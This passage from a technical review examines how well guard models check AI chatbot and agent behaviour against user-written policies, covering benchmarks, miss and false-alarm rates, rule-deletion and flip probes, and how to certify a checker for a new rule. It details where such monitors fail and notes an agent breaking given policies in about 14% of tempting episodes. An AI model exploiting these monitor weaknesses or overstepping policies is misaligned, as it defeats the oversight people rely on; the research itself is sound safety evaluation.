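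Fine-tuning helped less on other benchmarks. On PolicyGuardBench, which has rules for web agents, the miss rate was 9.93% both before and after fine-tuning. On VIOLA, which contains records of several agents working together, misses fell from 26 to 18 of 96 violating records, while false alarms rose from 11 to 12 of only 18 compliant ones.

GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are the newest models in any of these tests, and policy checking was difficult for both. Shang and colleagues used Sonnet 5 as the agent and gave it the policy directly, without a separate checker. It still carried out forbidden actions in 14.8% of the in-domain episodes that tempted it to do so and 13.2% of the out-of-domain ones.

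### Familiar rules on an unfamiliar website

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGuardBench, which is built from 733 records of an AI agent working on simulated websites. Each record lists the agent's actions, such as clicking a link or submitting a form. GPT-4o wrote two or three policies for each record, and 2,195 remained after filtering. Each policy contains a single rule, for example that the agent must not click "Delete" without an earlier confirmation step.

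Wen and colleagues then paired the policies with records from the same website. People labelled a sample of the pairs, then the language model gpt-oss-120B labelled the rest the same way, and people reviewed the pairs where its labels were uncertain or inconsistent. The final benchmark has 59,997 pairs, 42.4% of which are violations.

Fixed-taxonomy checkers did no better here than a checker that passes everything, which would be right on 57.5% of pairs. Llama Guard 2 matched that score, and Google's three ShieldGemma models scored between 54.6% and 57.4%. Llama Guard 1, 3 and 4 were right on only 42% to 43%, the score of a checker that flags everything.

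Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their checker, PolicyGuard-4B, on the benchmark's training pairs, and it was right on 90.1% of the test pairs. But they split the benchmark by record, not by policy. Each policy appears in about 27 pairs on average, so most test policies probably appeared in training too. The 90.1% therefore mainly measures accuracy on new cases under familiar rules. Even so, 90.3% of the checker's errors were misses, which works out to a miss rate of about 19% and a false alarm rate below 2%.

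To test transfer, Wen and colleagues left one website out of training at a time:

| Website left out | Accuracy on the four websites used in training | Accuracy on the website left out |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Map | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| Reddit | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Shop | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| Shop administration | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Average | 93.3% | 90.8% |

Accuracy fell by only 2.5 points on average, but the error rate rose by more than a third, from 6.7% to 9.2%. Wen and colleagues argue that a checker that relied on the quirks of particular websites would have lost much more. That is fair, but a checker could also rely on quirks that all five websites share. One agent produced all the records, and a standard procedure rewrote them with the same short list of verbs. GPT-4o wrote every policy under the same instructions, and gpt-oss-120B supplied most of the labels.

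The websites' rules also have much in common. A requirement to fill in mandatory fields before submitting a form means nearly the same on GitLab as on a shopping site, so many of the rules for an unseen website were probably rewordings of rules from training. Consistent with this, the 90.8% on unseen websites is no lower than the 90.1% that PolicyGuard-4B reached after training on all five websites. Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 89.6% without any training on the benchmark, so a capable model hardly needs examples of these rules.

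### What exceptions cost

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses harder policies. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, on ten subjects such as privacy, fraud and defamation, and each conversation comes with three policies. The level 0 policy has about 16 rules that a checker can judge separately. Roughly half are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but not anything the chatbot did. Level 1 keeps these rules and adds about 13 exceptions and conditions. In one privacy case, an exception waives a rule because the user has an urgent deadline, but it requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer has approved it. Level 2 rewrites everything in an invented vocabulary.

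The checker has to list every rule the conversation violates, usually five to seven. Zhang and colleagues' strictest score counts only lists that are exactly right, so a list with one missing or extra rule scores the same as one that is entirely wrong. They also tested the checker on one rule at a time, giving it the relevant parts of the policy, and then combined its answers into a list.

| Checker | Exactly right, level 0 | Exactly right, level 1 |
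|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall result among the models tested. Its score fell from 54.0% to 35.3% on policies with exceptions, but the increase from 16 rules to 29 could by itself account for the whole fall. A checker that judges each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get 52% of the 16-rule lists exactly right and 31% of the 29-rule lists.

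The results from testing one rule at a time agree with this. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with exceptions than without them, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120B lost 4 points instead of 37. The smaller model could usually apply an exception that stood next to its rule, but it failed when it had to find the relevant exceptions in a full policy and keep track of all the rules at once.

A long policy does not always cause such a collapse. *AdaGuard* reports results for policies of 1 to 100 rules, the same range used to train its checkers. The 8-billion-parameter checker listed exactly the right violations in 77.1% of all test cases and in 77.2% of those with more than 50 rules. The cases differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that training on long policies can remove much of the difficulty.

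Exceptions do cause errors of their own. At level 1, Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase in the conversation seemed to fit it, even though the rest ruled it out. They also tested FlexGuard, a checker designed for moved boundaries. It gives a continuous risk score, which lets a platform enforce its rules more or less strictly. When given one rule at a time, FlexGuard was exactly right in 26.7% of level 0 cases and only 6.2% of level 1 cases.

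### New subject areas

A checker trained on hate speech and violence may have to enforce a ban on discounts. DynaBench, by Hoover and colleagues, contains policies for business chatbots, covering subjects such as refunds, advertising claims and customer data. Its training set combines 5,000 rules into 40,000 policies. The 543 test cases use separate policies and conversations that people outlined by hand. No individual rule appears in both training and test, so DynaBench is one of the few benchmarks whose test rules were demonstrably absent from a checker's training, though many of the subjects recur.

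Hoover and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on different data and compared the results. The safety training data came from four public datasets whose labels they had turned into simple policies. WildGuard is a benchmark of ordinary safety violations.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench's training set | 68.0 | 75.4 |
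| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Safety training barely helped with business rules. But training on varied business rules, with no safety categories, produced about 70% of the gain from safety training on WildGuard. Variety in the training rules therefore seems to matter a great deal for transfer to a new subject.

F1 scores on DynaBench are easy to misread because a checker that flags every test case would score 65.9. The best DynaGuard checker, which Hoover and colleagues trained on both kinds of data, scored 73.1. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, even though they gave it the policy as an additional category of unsafe content. The WildGuard checker scored 20.9, although it averaged 80.0 on six safety benchmarks.

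*LPG* objects that DynaGuard was trained on DynaBench and probably overfits it. The separate test rules answer only part of this objection, because a checker can also adapt to a benchmark's policy style, format or typical violations. Hoover and colleagues also tested DynaGuard outside DynaBench, by having it check whether another model, Ministral-8B, followed instructions from a public test. Ministral-8B could then revise any answer that DynaGuard rejected. The share of correct answers rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three fixed-taxonomy checkers brought no improvement. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure DynaGuard's error rates on those instructions.

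*AdaGuard* provides a more direct comparison because it tests DynaGuard and AdaGuard on each other's benchmark. AdaGuard's benchmark, AdaptiveSafety, consists mainly of records of AI agents' actions, each paired with a policy. Readers can calculate both error rates from the published precision and recall. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability of violation for each rule.

| Checker | AdaptiveSafety: accuracy | Misses | False alarms | DynaBench: accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
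|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 76.8% | 25.1% | 21.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 27.0% | 44.8% | 80.1% | 31.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 6.2% | 41.6% | 83.1% | 25.1% | 9.1% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 11.8% | 23.4% | 83.6% | 28.1% | 5.1% |

AdaGuard's accuracy was 12.7 points lower on DynaBench than on its own benchmark, AdaptiveSafety. DynaGuard's was 16 points lower on AdaptiveSafety than on its own benchmark, DynaBench. AdaptiveSafety seems to be harder, since GPT-5.2 also did worse on it, and this may explain part of DynaGuard's loss but not AdaGuard's. AdaGuard was 13 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on AdaptiveSafety but 6 points behind it on DynaBench. The benchmarks differ in format as well as rules. *AdaGuard* says its results don't establish transfer without further training.

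PolicyGuard-4B made the opposite error and was too lenient when Shang and colleagues tested it on their own rules. It missed 34% of forbidden actions in the in-domain test and 29% in the out-of-domain test, compared with about 19% of violations on its own benchmark. Its false alarm rate stayed below 3%. These tests had it judge one action at a time, although it had trained on complete records, but it missed about as many violations when they gave it complete records. A team therefore can't assume that unfamiliar rules will make a checker too strict, or that they will make it too lenient.

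The rules in these benchmarks come from researchers and language models. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, instead extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 official documents, including laws, professional guidelines and platform policies. They then had language models write violating and compliant texts for the rules and ran 19 checkers on them. The miss rates of a single checker varied enormously between subjects:

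| Source of the rules | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 14% | 24% | 14% |
| Messaging platforms | 64% | 45% | 15% |
| Finance | 17% | 39% | 23% |
| Code generation | 64% | 71% | 50% |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 40% | 97% | 10% |
| EU AI Act | 47% | 96% | 27% |

A team that tested Llama Guard 4 only on cybersecurity would think it usable, yet it missed nearly every violation of the two European laws. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version, missed far fewer, so an error rate measured on one version of a checker may not hold for a later one. Kang and colleagues don't establish which subjects each checker's training covered, so some of the differences between subjects may have nothing to do with unfamiliar rules.

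### Concepts that exist only in the policy

Level 2 of SafePyramid comes closest to a test of newly defined concepts. It restates the kinds of rules in level 1 in a fictional framework whose terms have no meaning outside the policy, so a checker has to learn them from the text. GPT-5.5 gave an exactly correct list in 12.9% of cases. gpt-oss-safeguard-120B did so in 0.2% of cases when given the whole policy and 8.0% when given one rule at a time. No model can have trained on these policies unless the benchmark leaked into its training data.

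These percentages again combine the difficulty of each rule with the number of rules, now 33 on average. A second measure in the benchmark helps to separate the two. It divides the number of wrong decisions by the number of rules that either the checker or the correct answer lists as violated. For GPT-5.5 at level 0, the result is 10.3%. Since a conversation violates 5.5 rules on average, GPT-5.5 made between 0.57 and 0.63 wrong decisions per conversation. The lower figure applies if they were all misses and the higher one if they were all false alarms. With 16.1 rules per policy, it was wrong on 3.5% to 3.9% of rules. The same calculation for the other results gives:

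| Checker | Rules judged wrongly, level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 3.5–3.9% | 3.4–4.0% | 6.3–9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 4.5–5.1% | 2.5–2.8% | 5.6–7.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 6.1–7.5% | 11–24% | 14–43% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 4.6–5.4% | 3.0–3.5% | 6.6–9.7% |

For GPT-5.5, exceptions left the error per rule about the same, while the fictional framework roughly doubled it. That loss is real but much milder than a fall from 54.0% to 12.9% suggests. The error per rule is the more useful measure for a team that adds one rule and wants to know how often the checker will misjudge it, while exact lists matter more to a team that needs a complete list of violations.

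Some of the doubling may still have other causes. GPT-5.4 wrote the level 0 policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro the exceptions and conditions, and Claude Opus 4.6 the fictional frameworks, so the writer changed along with the level. The level 2 inputs are also about 50% longer than those at level 1. Nobody measured how well people do on this task, which might be hard for them too.

The results do support OpenAI's statement about reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from "low" to "xhigh", a more lenient version of the list score hardly changed at level 0, but it rose by 5.5 points at level 1 and by 14.5 at level 2, where the policy was least familiar. The difficulty remained, since the 12.9% comes from GPT-5.5 at its highest setting.

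Performance on ordinary rules poorly predicted performance on invented ones. Grok 4.3 gave exactly right lists for 52.7% of level 0 cases, almost as many as GPT-5.5, but for only 3.5% of level 2 cases.

### Why these scores are not guarantees

Testing whether a guarantee transfers requires choosing a threshold that meets a stated error rate under old rules, keeping it fixed, and measuring the error rate under new ones. None of these benchmarks included this test. The results for Jev come closest, because *AdaGuard* used a threshold of 0.5 on both datasets and counted a case as a violation if any rule's probability reached it.

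Jev's accuracy was almost the same on AdaptiveSafety (82.4%) and DynaBench (83.6%), but its miss rate was 11.8% on AdaptiveSafety and 28.1% on DynaBench. A team that tested only on AdaptiveSafety, where Jev missed 59 of 500 violations, would have calculated an exact binomial 95% upper bound of about 14.5% on the miss rate. The miss rate on DynaBench is nearly twice that. A team that tested only on DynaBench would have underestimated Jev's false alarm rate on AdaptiveSafety, which is 23.4% compared with 5.1% on DynaBench. Stable accuracy can therefore hide large changes in both error rates. OpenAI's published scores for gpt-oss-safeguard and the main results for PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench include only accuracy or F1, not the miss rate.

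The choice of threshold can matter more than training. Shang and colleagues' checker gives each action a verdict ranging from "pass" to "block", and in their main results only "block" stops the action. Also stopping actions the checker marked for verification or modification would have cut the untrained model's in-domain misses from 19.6% to 3.2%, but raised false alarms from 3.6% to 14.6%. Ten rounds of training at the original threshold cut misses only to 8.2%. They fixed the threshold before testing, but didn't choose it to meet a particular error rate.

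A threshold on a checker's confidence is harder to carry over to new rules because the same confidence doesn't always mean the same chance of being right. Liu and colleagues found this when they tested guard models in 2024. WildGuard's expected calibration error was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. For the first Llama Guard, it ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%. The datasets define unsafe content differently, so moving between them partly changes the rule as well as the cases. Kang and colleagues left confidence out of their comparison because they couldn't get it from some of the commercial checkers and saw no clear evidence that the others' probabilities are calibrated.

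Liu and colleagues also tried correcting guard models' confidence after training. Contextual calibration, which adjusts for a model's built-in preference for one answer, worked well on prompts. It needs no labelled validation cases, so it could be useful for a new rule that has no labels yet. But better average calibration doesn't bound the miss rate under that rule, and the experiments covered guard models with largely fixed categories.

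All of these measurements are only as reliable as their labels. Language models supplied many of the labels, and in most of the benchmarks people checked only some of them. For SafePyramid, three models voted on each rule, and experts agreed with over 90% of the results they reviewed. Reviewers of DynaBench's test set agreed with 24 of 25 labels. Shang and colleagues kept only cases where an executable check gave a definite answer and a reviewer approved the label. The executable check alone removed 27% of the in-domain candidates and 38% of the out-of-domain ones. If the discarded cases were the ambiguous ones, error rates in real use would be higher than those measured.

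For PolicyGuardBench, the uncertainty about the labels is larger than the accuracy loss the benchmark was meant to measure. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they disagreed with the benchmark on 10.2%. The checkers disagreed with it on 9.2% of pairs from unseen websites. If the 287 pairs are typical, the checkers could disagree with people on anywhere from 1% to 19.4% of pairs, by the triangle inequality. The figure could be near the lower end if the checkers and people reject the same faulty labels, or near the upper end if the checkers have learned gpt-oss-120B's mistakes.

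## Do checkers apply the rule they are given?

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark score wouldn't show how a checker reaches its verdicts. A checker that looks for nudity regardless of the rule, like the one described earlier, can score well on all of a team's old rules and fail on the first new rule that doesn't fit this habit. Several tests from 2026 check for such habits by changing the rules, keeping the case the same, and recording whether the verdict changes.

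### Deleting and reordering rules

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao) takes DynaBench conversations that violate a policy and deletes only the violated rules from the policy. Each conversation then complies with the remaining rules, so a checker should change its verdict from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a general model not specially trained as a checker, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues had trained to apply user-written policies, did so in only 36%.

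The policy does affect DynaGuard's verdicts. When Li, Zhao and Xiao deleted every rule, all three checkers passed nearly everything and their F1 scores fell below 6. DynaGuard thus responds to the presence of a policy but much less to its content, as if it flagged suspicious conversations whenever it was given any rules. A DynaBench policy has almost 14 rules on average, so some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct because a second rule covers the same conversation, but this could hardly explain a gap of 46 points.

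*LPG* concludes that fine-tuning eroded the ability to reason about policies. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because it compares DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter checker, with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter general model, rather than with the model DynaGuard was fine-tuned from. DynaGuard was also the more useful checker. With the full policy, its F1 was 56.6, compared with 26.9 for Qwen3-4B without reasoning, which missed most violations.

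The second probe changes only the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect any verdict. The cases come from a different benchmark, GuardSet-X.

| Checker | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Verdict consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

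DynaGuard's error rate rose from 18% to 26% although no rule had changed. GuardReasoner became more accurate, which is no more reassuring, since its accuracy on the original list was partly an accident of order. A team that inserts a new rule at the top of its policy moves all the old ones, so it may lose its guarantee for those as well. (*LPG* also cites standard deviations of 31 to 47 points as a sign of instability, but they add nothing. For a consistency rate p, the standard deviation is simply √(p(1 − p)).)

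### A checker that cites the right rule without needing it

Li, Zhao and Xiao then built their own checker, the latent policy guardrail (LPG), on Qwen3-4B. A larger model writes its reasoning for each training case in three stages: what the user is trying to do, which rules are relevant, and a verdict with the numbers of the violated rules. LPG learns to replace the first two stages with ten internal vectors, four for the intent and six for the rules, and writes only the verdict. Two training losses tie the vectors to the written reasoning. One matches LPG's internal states at chosen points to the same model's states when it processes the full written reasoning. The other trains LPG to reconstruct a summary of each stage from its vectors.

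The roughly 40,000 training cases come with varied lists of rules in random order, to stop the checker from memorising positions. This seems to have worked. LPG's accuracy fell only from 73.9% on the original DynaBench to 72.2% on a version with shuffled policies and some violated rules deleted, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. But 72.2% is not high. If the deletions were as described, only about 34% of the altered cases are still violations, so a checker that passes everything would be right on about 66%.

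Another group then ran the rule-deletion probe on LPG itself. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) deleted the violated rule from 182 cases that LPG had flagged, and the verdict changed to safe in only 44.5% of them. Reordering the rules left 92.5% of verdicts unchanged. When the violated rule was in the list, LPG cited its number correctly in 91% to 95% of cases.

A checker can therefore cite the right rule even when its verdict does not depend on that rule, so the rule numbers it cites do not prove that it applies the policy. This may be because every unsafe case in LPG's training came with the rule it violated, so a model could do well by first recognising harmful content and then looking for the rule that fitted best. Random order does not discourage this strategy.

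### One image under two policies

Ordinary accuracy can hide a checker's failure to apply the rule it is given, because most policy changes leave most labels unchanged. *Case as Judge* (2026) includes a set of social media posts that expert moderators labelled under a policy on hostility between men and women. Revisions to the policy changed 10,000 labels, a fifth of the total. A checker that labelled every post correctly under the old policy but ignored the revisions would still be right on 80% of posts.

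PolicyShiftBench, the image benchmark of Song and colleagues, has a score that such a checker can't pass. To build it, three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a readable licence plate or has a medical context. A majority vote settled the 2.5% of answers on which they disagreed. The benchmark's logical formulas then turned the answers into labels. For example, the policy for street-view services blocks an image if it shows

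a clear face OR a licence plate OR an identity or bank card OR a phone number or address

while the policy for social sharing blocks only the last two. A photograph of a parked car with a readable plate therefore violates the first policy and complies with the second. Each prompt combines seven such policies, one for each risk category, and the image should be blocked if any of them blocks it.

The flip score compares prompts that share an image and a risk category but have different correct answers. For each image and category it is

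(pairs with both verdicts right) / (all pairs with different correct answers)

and the final score is the average over all images and categories. Suppose an image appears with two policies that block it and one that permits it. That makes two pairs. A checker that flags the image every time has an F1 of 80 on these three prompts but a flip score of 0. A checker that guesses at random would get 25 on average.

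| Checker | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Average F1 | Average flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.1% | 52.3% | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5% | 50.7% | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.5% | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1% | 78.3% | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6% | 61.1% | 66.7 | 64.8 |
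| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The F1 of GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a checker built to reason about images, looks respectable compared with GPT-5.4's. But its flip score is 3.2, far lower than guessing would get, because it nearly always gives both prompts in a pair the same verdict.

Song and colleagues trained the last two checkers themselves on 16 of the 28 policies, the "familiar" ones. Both checkers were much less accurate on the other 12, which were held out of training. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better on the held-out policies than on the familiar ones, as did the people in the blind check (90% against 88%), so the held-out policies are not harder for everyone. Training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 31.8 points on familiar policies and by 19.2 on held-out ones, so about 60% of the gain carried over. Only about a quarter of the gain carried over for the 3B model,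 which had started close to 50% accuracy on both sets.

The drop in accuracy understates the rise in missed violations. Half of the cases in each set are violations, so both error rates can be calculated from accuracy and F1. The 7B checker missed about 10% of violations under familiar policies and 39% under held-out ones, while its false alarm rate rose only from 17% to 21%. The 3B checker's miss rate rose from 20% to 64%. A team that tested the 7B checker on the familiar cases and treated them as independent would have computed a 95% upper bound of about 12.5% on its miss rate, roughly a third of the actual rate under held-out policies.

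### The rule that did most of the damage

Most of the 7B checker's new misses come from the held-out privacy policy. This policy is for a page where customers upload identity documents, and it blocks every image that does not show an identity document or bank card. The two privacy policies in the main training set instead block images that show these documents or cards.

On the 150 held-out privacy cases, the 7B checker was right 15.3% of the time and the 3B checker 10.7%. These cases all appear to be violations, because a model that flagged almost nothing was wrong on all of them. The 7B checker therefore missed about 85% of them, which accounts for roughly 127 of its 194 misses under held-out policies. It missed about 19% of the remaining held-out violations, still almost twice the miss rate under familiar policies.

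The policy is clear enough to apply, since Gemini was right on 92.0% of the same cases. The trained checkers had evidently learned what privacy violations usually look like, and that knowledge made them less accurate here. Their flip scores did little to predict this failure. The 7B checker scored 70.4 on the held-out set, probably because that set has only one privacy policy and so no pair of privacy policies with opposite answers.

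This rule would count as a new combination of known concepts under the grades of novelty described earlier, since it only adds a "not" to a familiar concept. Yet it caused far more errors than the other held-out policies. A team can't assume that its checker will apply a new rule correctly just because every word in it appears in the old rules.

### Training on flip pairs

*CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model for labelling content and explains why to train it on contradictory policies. If the same content gets different labels under different policies, the model can only be accurate by reading the policy. This works only if the policies are unambiguous, because a vague rule lets the model fall back on the standard of harm it already learned.

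In the first of two training stages, Song and colleagues trained their checkers on 3,000 cases with the order and numbering of the policies randomised. This raised average F1 by 1.2 points for the 3B model and 7.2 for the 7B model, compared with training on a fixed presentation. But the 7B model's flip score on held-out policies fell by 9.7 points, so varying the presentation removed one shortcut and left others, as it did with LPG.

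The second stage used 1,908 flip pairs, built partly with 14 extra policies that appear in neither test set. Let q⁺ be an image together with a policy that blocks it, q⁻ the same image with a policy that permits it, and s the checker's score for "violation". The pairwise loss is

max( 0, m − [ s(q⁺) − s(q⁻) ] )

where m is the margin by which the first score should exceed the second. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the loss is 0.6. A checker that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is always m, however well it recognises what is in the image. Invariance methods penalise a model for behaving differently in different environments, whereas this loss penalises it for behaving the same.

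The second stage also uses losses that reward the right verdict on each prompt separately. When Song and colleagues kept these but removed the pairwise loss, average F1 was 10.6 points lower for the 3B model and 17.7 points lower for the 7B model, which left both worse than after the first stage. So training on flip pairs was not enough by itself, and the checker had to learn from the comparison within each pair.

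The benefit of the full second stage is less clear. For the 7B model, the flip score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on held-out policies but fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on familiar ones. For the 3B model, the held-out flip score fell from 52.2 to 50.5. The 7B model's accuracy on held-out policies rose by only 2.7 points, and the published figures imply that its miss rate fell from about 55% to 39% while its false alarm rate rose from 11% to 21%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model flagging more cases overall, which a lower threshold could also have achieved.

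Some evidence suggests that a checker's training transfers to policies that other people wrote. On the five policies from Piao and colleagues, PolicyShiftGuard-7B reached an F1 of 61.7 averaged over both classes, compared with 48.7 for its base model. It still scored well below its results on familiar policies.

### Why did reasoning help some checkers and hurt others?

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B better at both of *LPG*'s probes, and it also helped after training. On the altered DynaBench, a version of LPG that gave its verdict directly was right on 68.1% of cases, and one that wrote out its reasoning was right on about 73.1%. With the ten internal vectors, LPG was right on 72.2% in roughly a fifth of the time. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5, most of all on the invented policies of Zhang and colleagues.

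Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their 7B checker had an average F1 of 76.9 when it answered directly and 64.6 when they trained it to reason first. They conclude that reasoning first is less effective for this task.

The harm came from the training rather than from the task or misread images, because reasoning helped untrained models on the same images. It raised the flip score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6 to 29.8, and that of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 4.4 to 17.8.

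The gap between 76.9 and 64.6 also mixes two differences. In the second stage, the checkers that answered directly had the pairwise loss, while those that reasoned learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and good explanations. The first stage is a fairer comparison because both versions learned from the same 3,000 cases:

| Model after the first stage | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Flip score, held-out policies |
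|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, direct answer | 86.1% | 60.7% | 52.2 |
| 3B, with reasoning | 73.4% | 61.5% | 41.9 |
| 7B, direct answer | 88.3% | 67.2% | 57.5 |
| 7B, with reasoning | 78.2% | 63.0% | 41.4 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy mostly on familiar policies. On held-out policies, the 7B model lost 4 points of accuracy and the 3B model lost none, but reasoning lowered their flip scores by 10 and 16 points.

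Another possible cause is the quality of the written reasons. The model that wrote them started with the correct answer and had to justify it in three sentences, so the checkers may have learned to produce justifications instead of working out a verdict. However, the larger model that wrote the reasoning for LPG's training also started with the correct answer, and reasoning still helped LPG.

A better explanation may be that training with reasoning puts too little weight on the verdict. A direct answer has about five tokens, all of which concern the verdict. With reasoning, most of the tokens that the checker learns to predict belong to the explanation, so the verdict contributes little to the loss. An ablation in *LPG* is consistent with this. One of LPG's losses trains its internal state at the start of the verdict to match the state it has there after processing the full written reasoning,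 and removing this loss lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by giving the verdict more weight in Song and colleagues' reasoning version.

The order of verdict and reasoning matters too. *SingGuard* describes a checker that gives a verdict first and then, in its slow mode, goes through the rules one by one before giving a final answer. Its developers were concerned that the first verdict would anchor the reasoning, so they excluded the token for that verdict from the updates during reinforcement learning. In slow mode the checker was right on 74.2% of cases with changing rules, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B, but this gain also reflects all its other training. Anchoring can't explain Song and colleagues' result, since their reasoning checkers gave no verdict until the end.

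### Evidence from writing under unfamiliar rules

Research on instruction following has more evidence on unfamiliar rules, but it tests whether models can follow a rule when writing, not whether they can judge if a text breaks one. The rules constrain the output, for example by limiting the number of sentences or requiring a certain word. Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree on whether training on known constraints helps models follow unseen ones.

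In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models overfit. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, the usual benchmark, which has 25 kinds of constraint, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, which adds 58 new kinds. In *VERIF*, by contrast, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) report good generalisation. They trained models on five types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style), using code and a language model to check the answers. One model went from meeting every constraint on 68.4% of IFEval prompts to doing so on 84.5%, and it improved on most types of constraint, including some absent from training.

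The two results are compatible. Peng and colleagues measured an improvement on the older benchmark, whose remaining constraint types are often closely similar to the five they trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues tested models on constraints chosen to be challenging, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so a low score there may reflect difficulty as well as overfitting. Their training experiment also shows transfer to new constraints. After training on IFEval's constraints and 29 additional ones, none of them in IFBench, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, where it still got more than half of the answers wrong.

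Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the training constraints:

- **Values.** Models trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences, say, and tested with limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range. A wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as the tested range alone.
- **Kinds.** Leaving out all constraints on length or on keywords hurt IFEval scores most. Leaving out those on upper and lower case made almost no difference.
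- **Combinations.** Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two.

*From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) only partly agrees with the last finding. In that study, training on several constraints at once generally beat training on single ones, but the gains were mostly on prompts with one to three constraints. On prompts with four or five, the trained models often did worse than before training.

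The first finding is the most suggestive for checkers. A new limit is one of the mildest changes to a policy, and a team can easily prepare for it by training on limits well beyond those it currently uses. The results for reasoning also follow a familiar pattern. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7% on IFBench when trained from its base version with a reasoning format, while the instruction-tuned version trained without that format scored 45.9%. On IFEval, the instruction-tuned version scored slightly higher. Because the starting models differ, reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

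It is unclear how far any of this applies to judging. A model may find it easier to recognise a sentence that breaks a rule than to avoid writing one, but the reverse also happens. In a preliminary test, Peng and colleagues asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the worse response broke a rule on length, format or keywords, the model picked the right one only 31.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for automatically generated code. For rules on style and content, the model was right 48.1% of the time and the code 13.2%. These are the rules a team needs a checker for, but IFBench contains only constraints that code can verify.

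## How can a checker be certified for a new rule before use?

The most direct way to certify a checker for a new rule is to collect violations of that rule, run the checker on them and count the misses. This requires no assumptions about the old rules, and few cases are enough for a modest guarantee.

### Counting misses under the new rule

Suppose the team has fixed the checker, the threshold and the wording of the rule, and then tests n fresh violations drawn independently from those the checker will meet. If the true miss rate is p, the checker catches all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The binomial bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, so certifying a miss rate below p without a single miss takes

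n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

violations, or roughly 3/p when p is small. If the test allows one miss, the probability that must fall to 5% is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Miss rate to rule out | Violations needed, no misses | Violations needed, one miss | Random images to label for the no-miss test, if 2% are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 15,000 |
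| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 150,000 |

Allowing one miss raises the number of violations required from 59 to 93, an increase of almost 60%. The team also has to decide in advance how many misses to allow. If it plans to test 59 violations but adds 34 more if it sees one miss, a checker with a true miss rate of exactly 5% passes 7.5% of the time.

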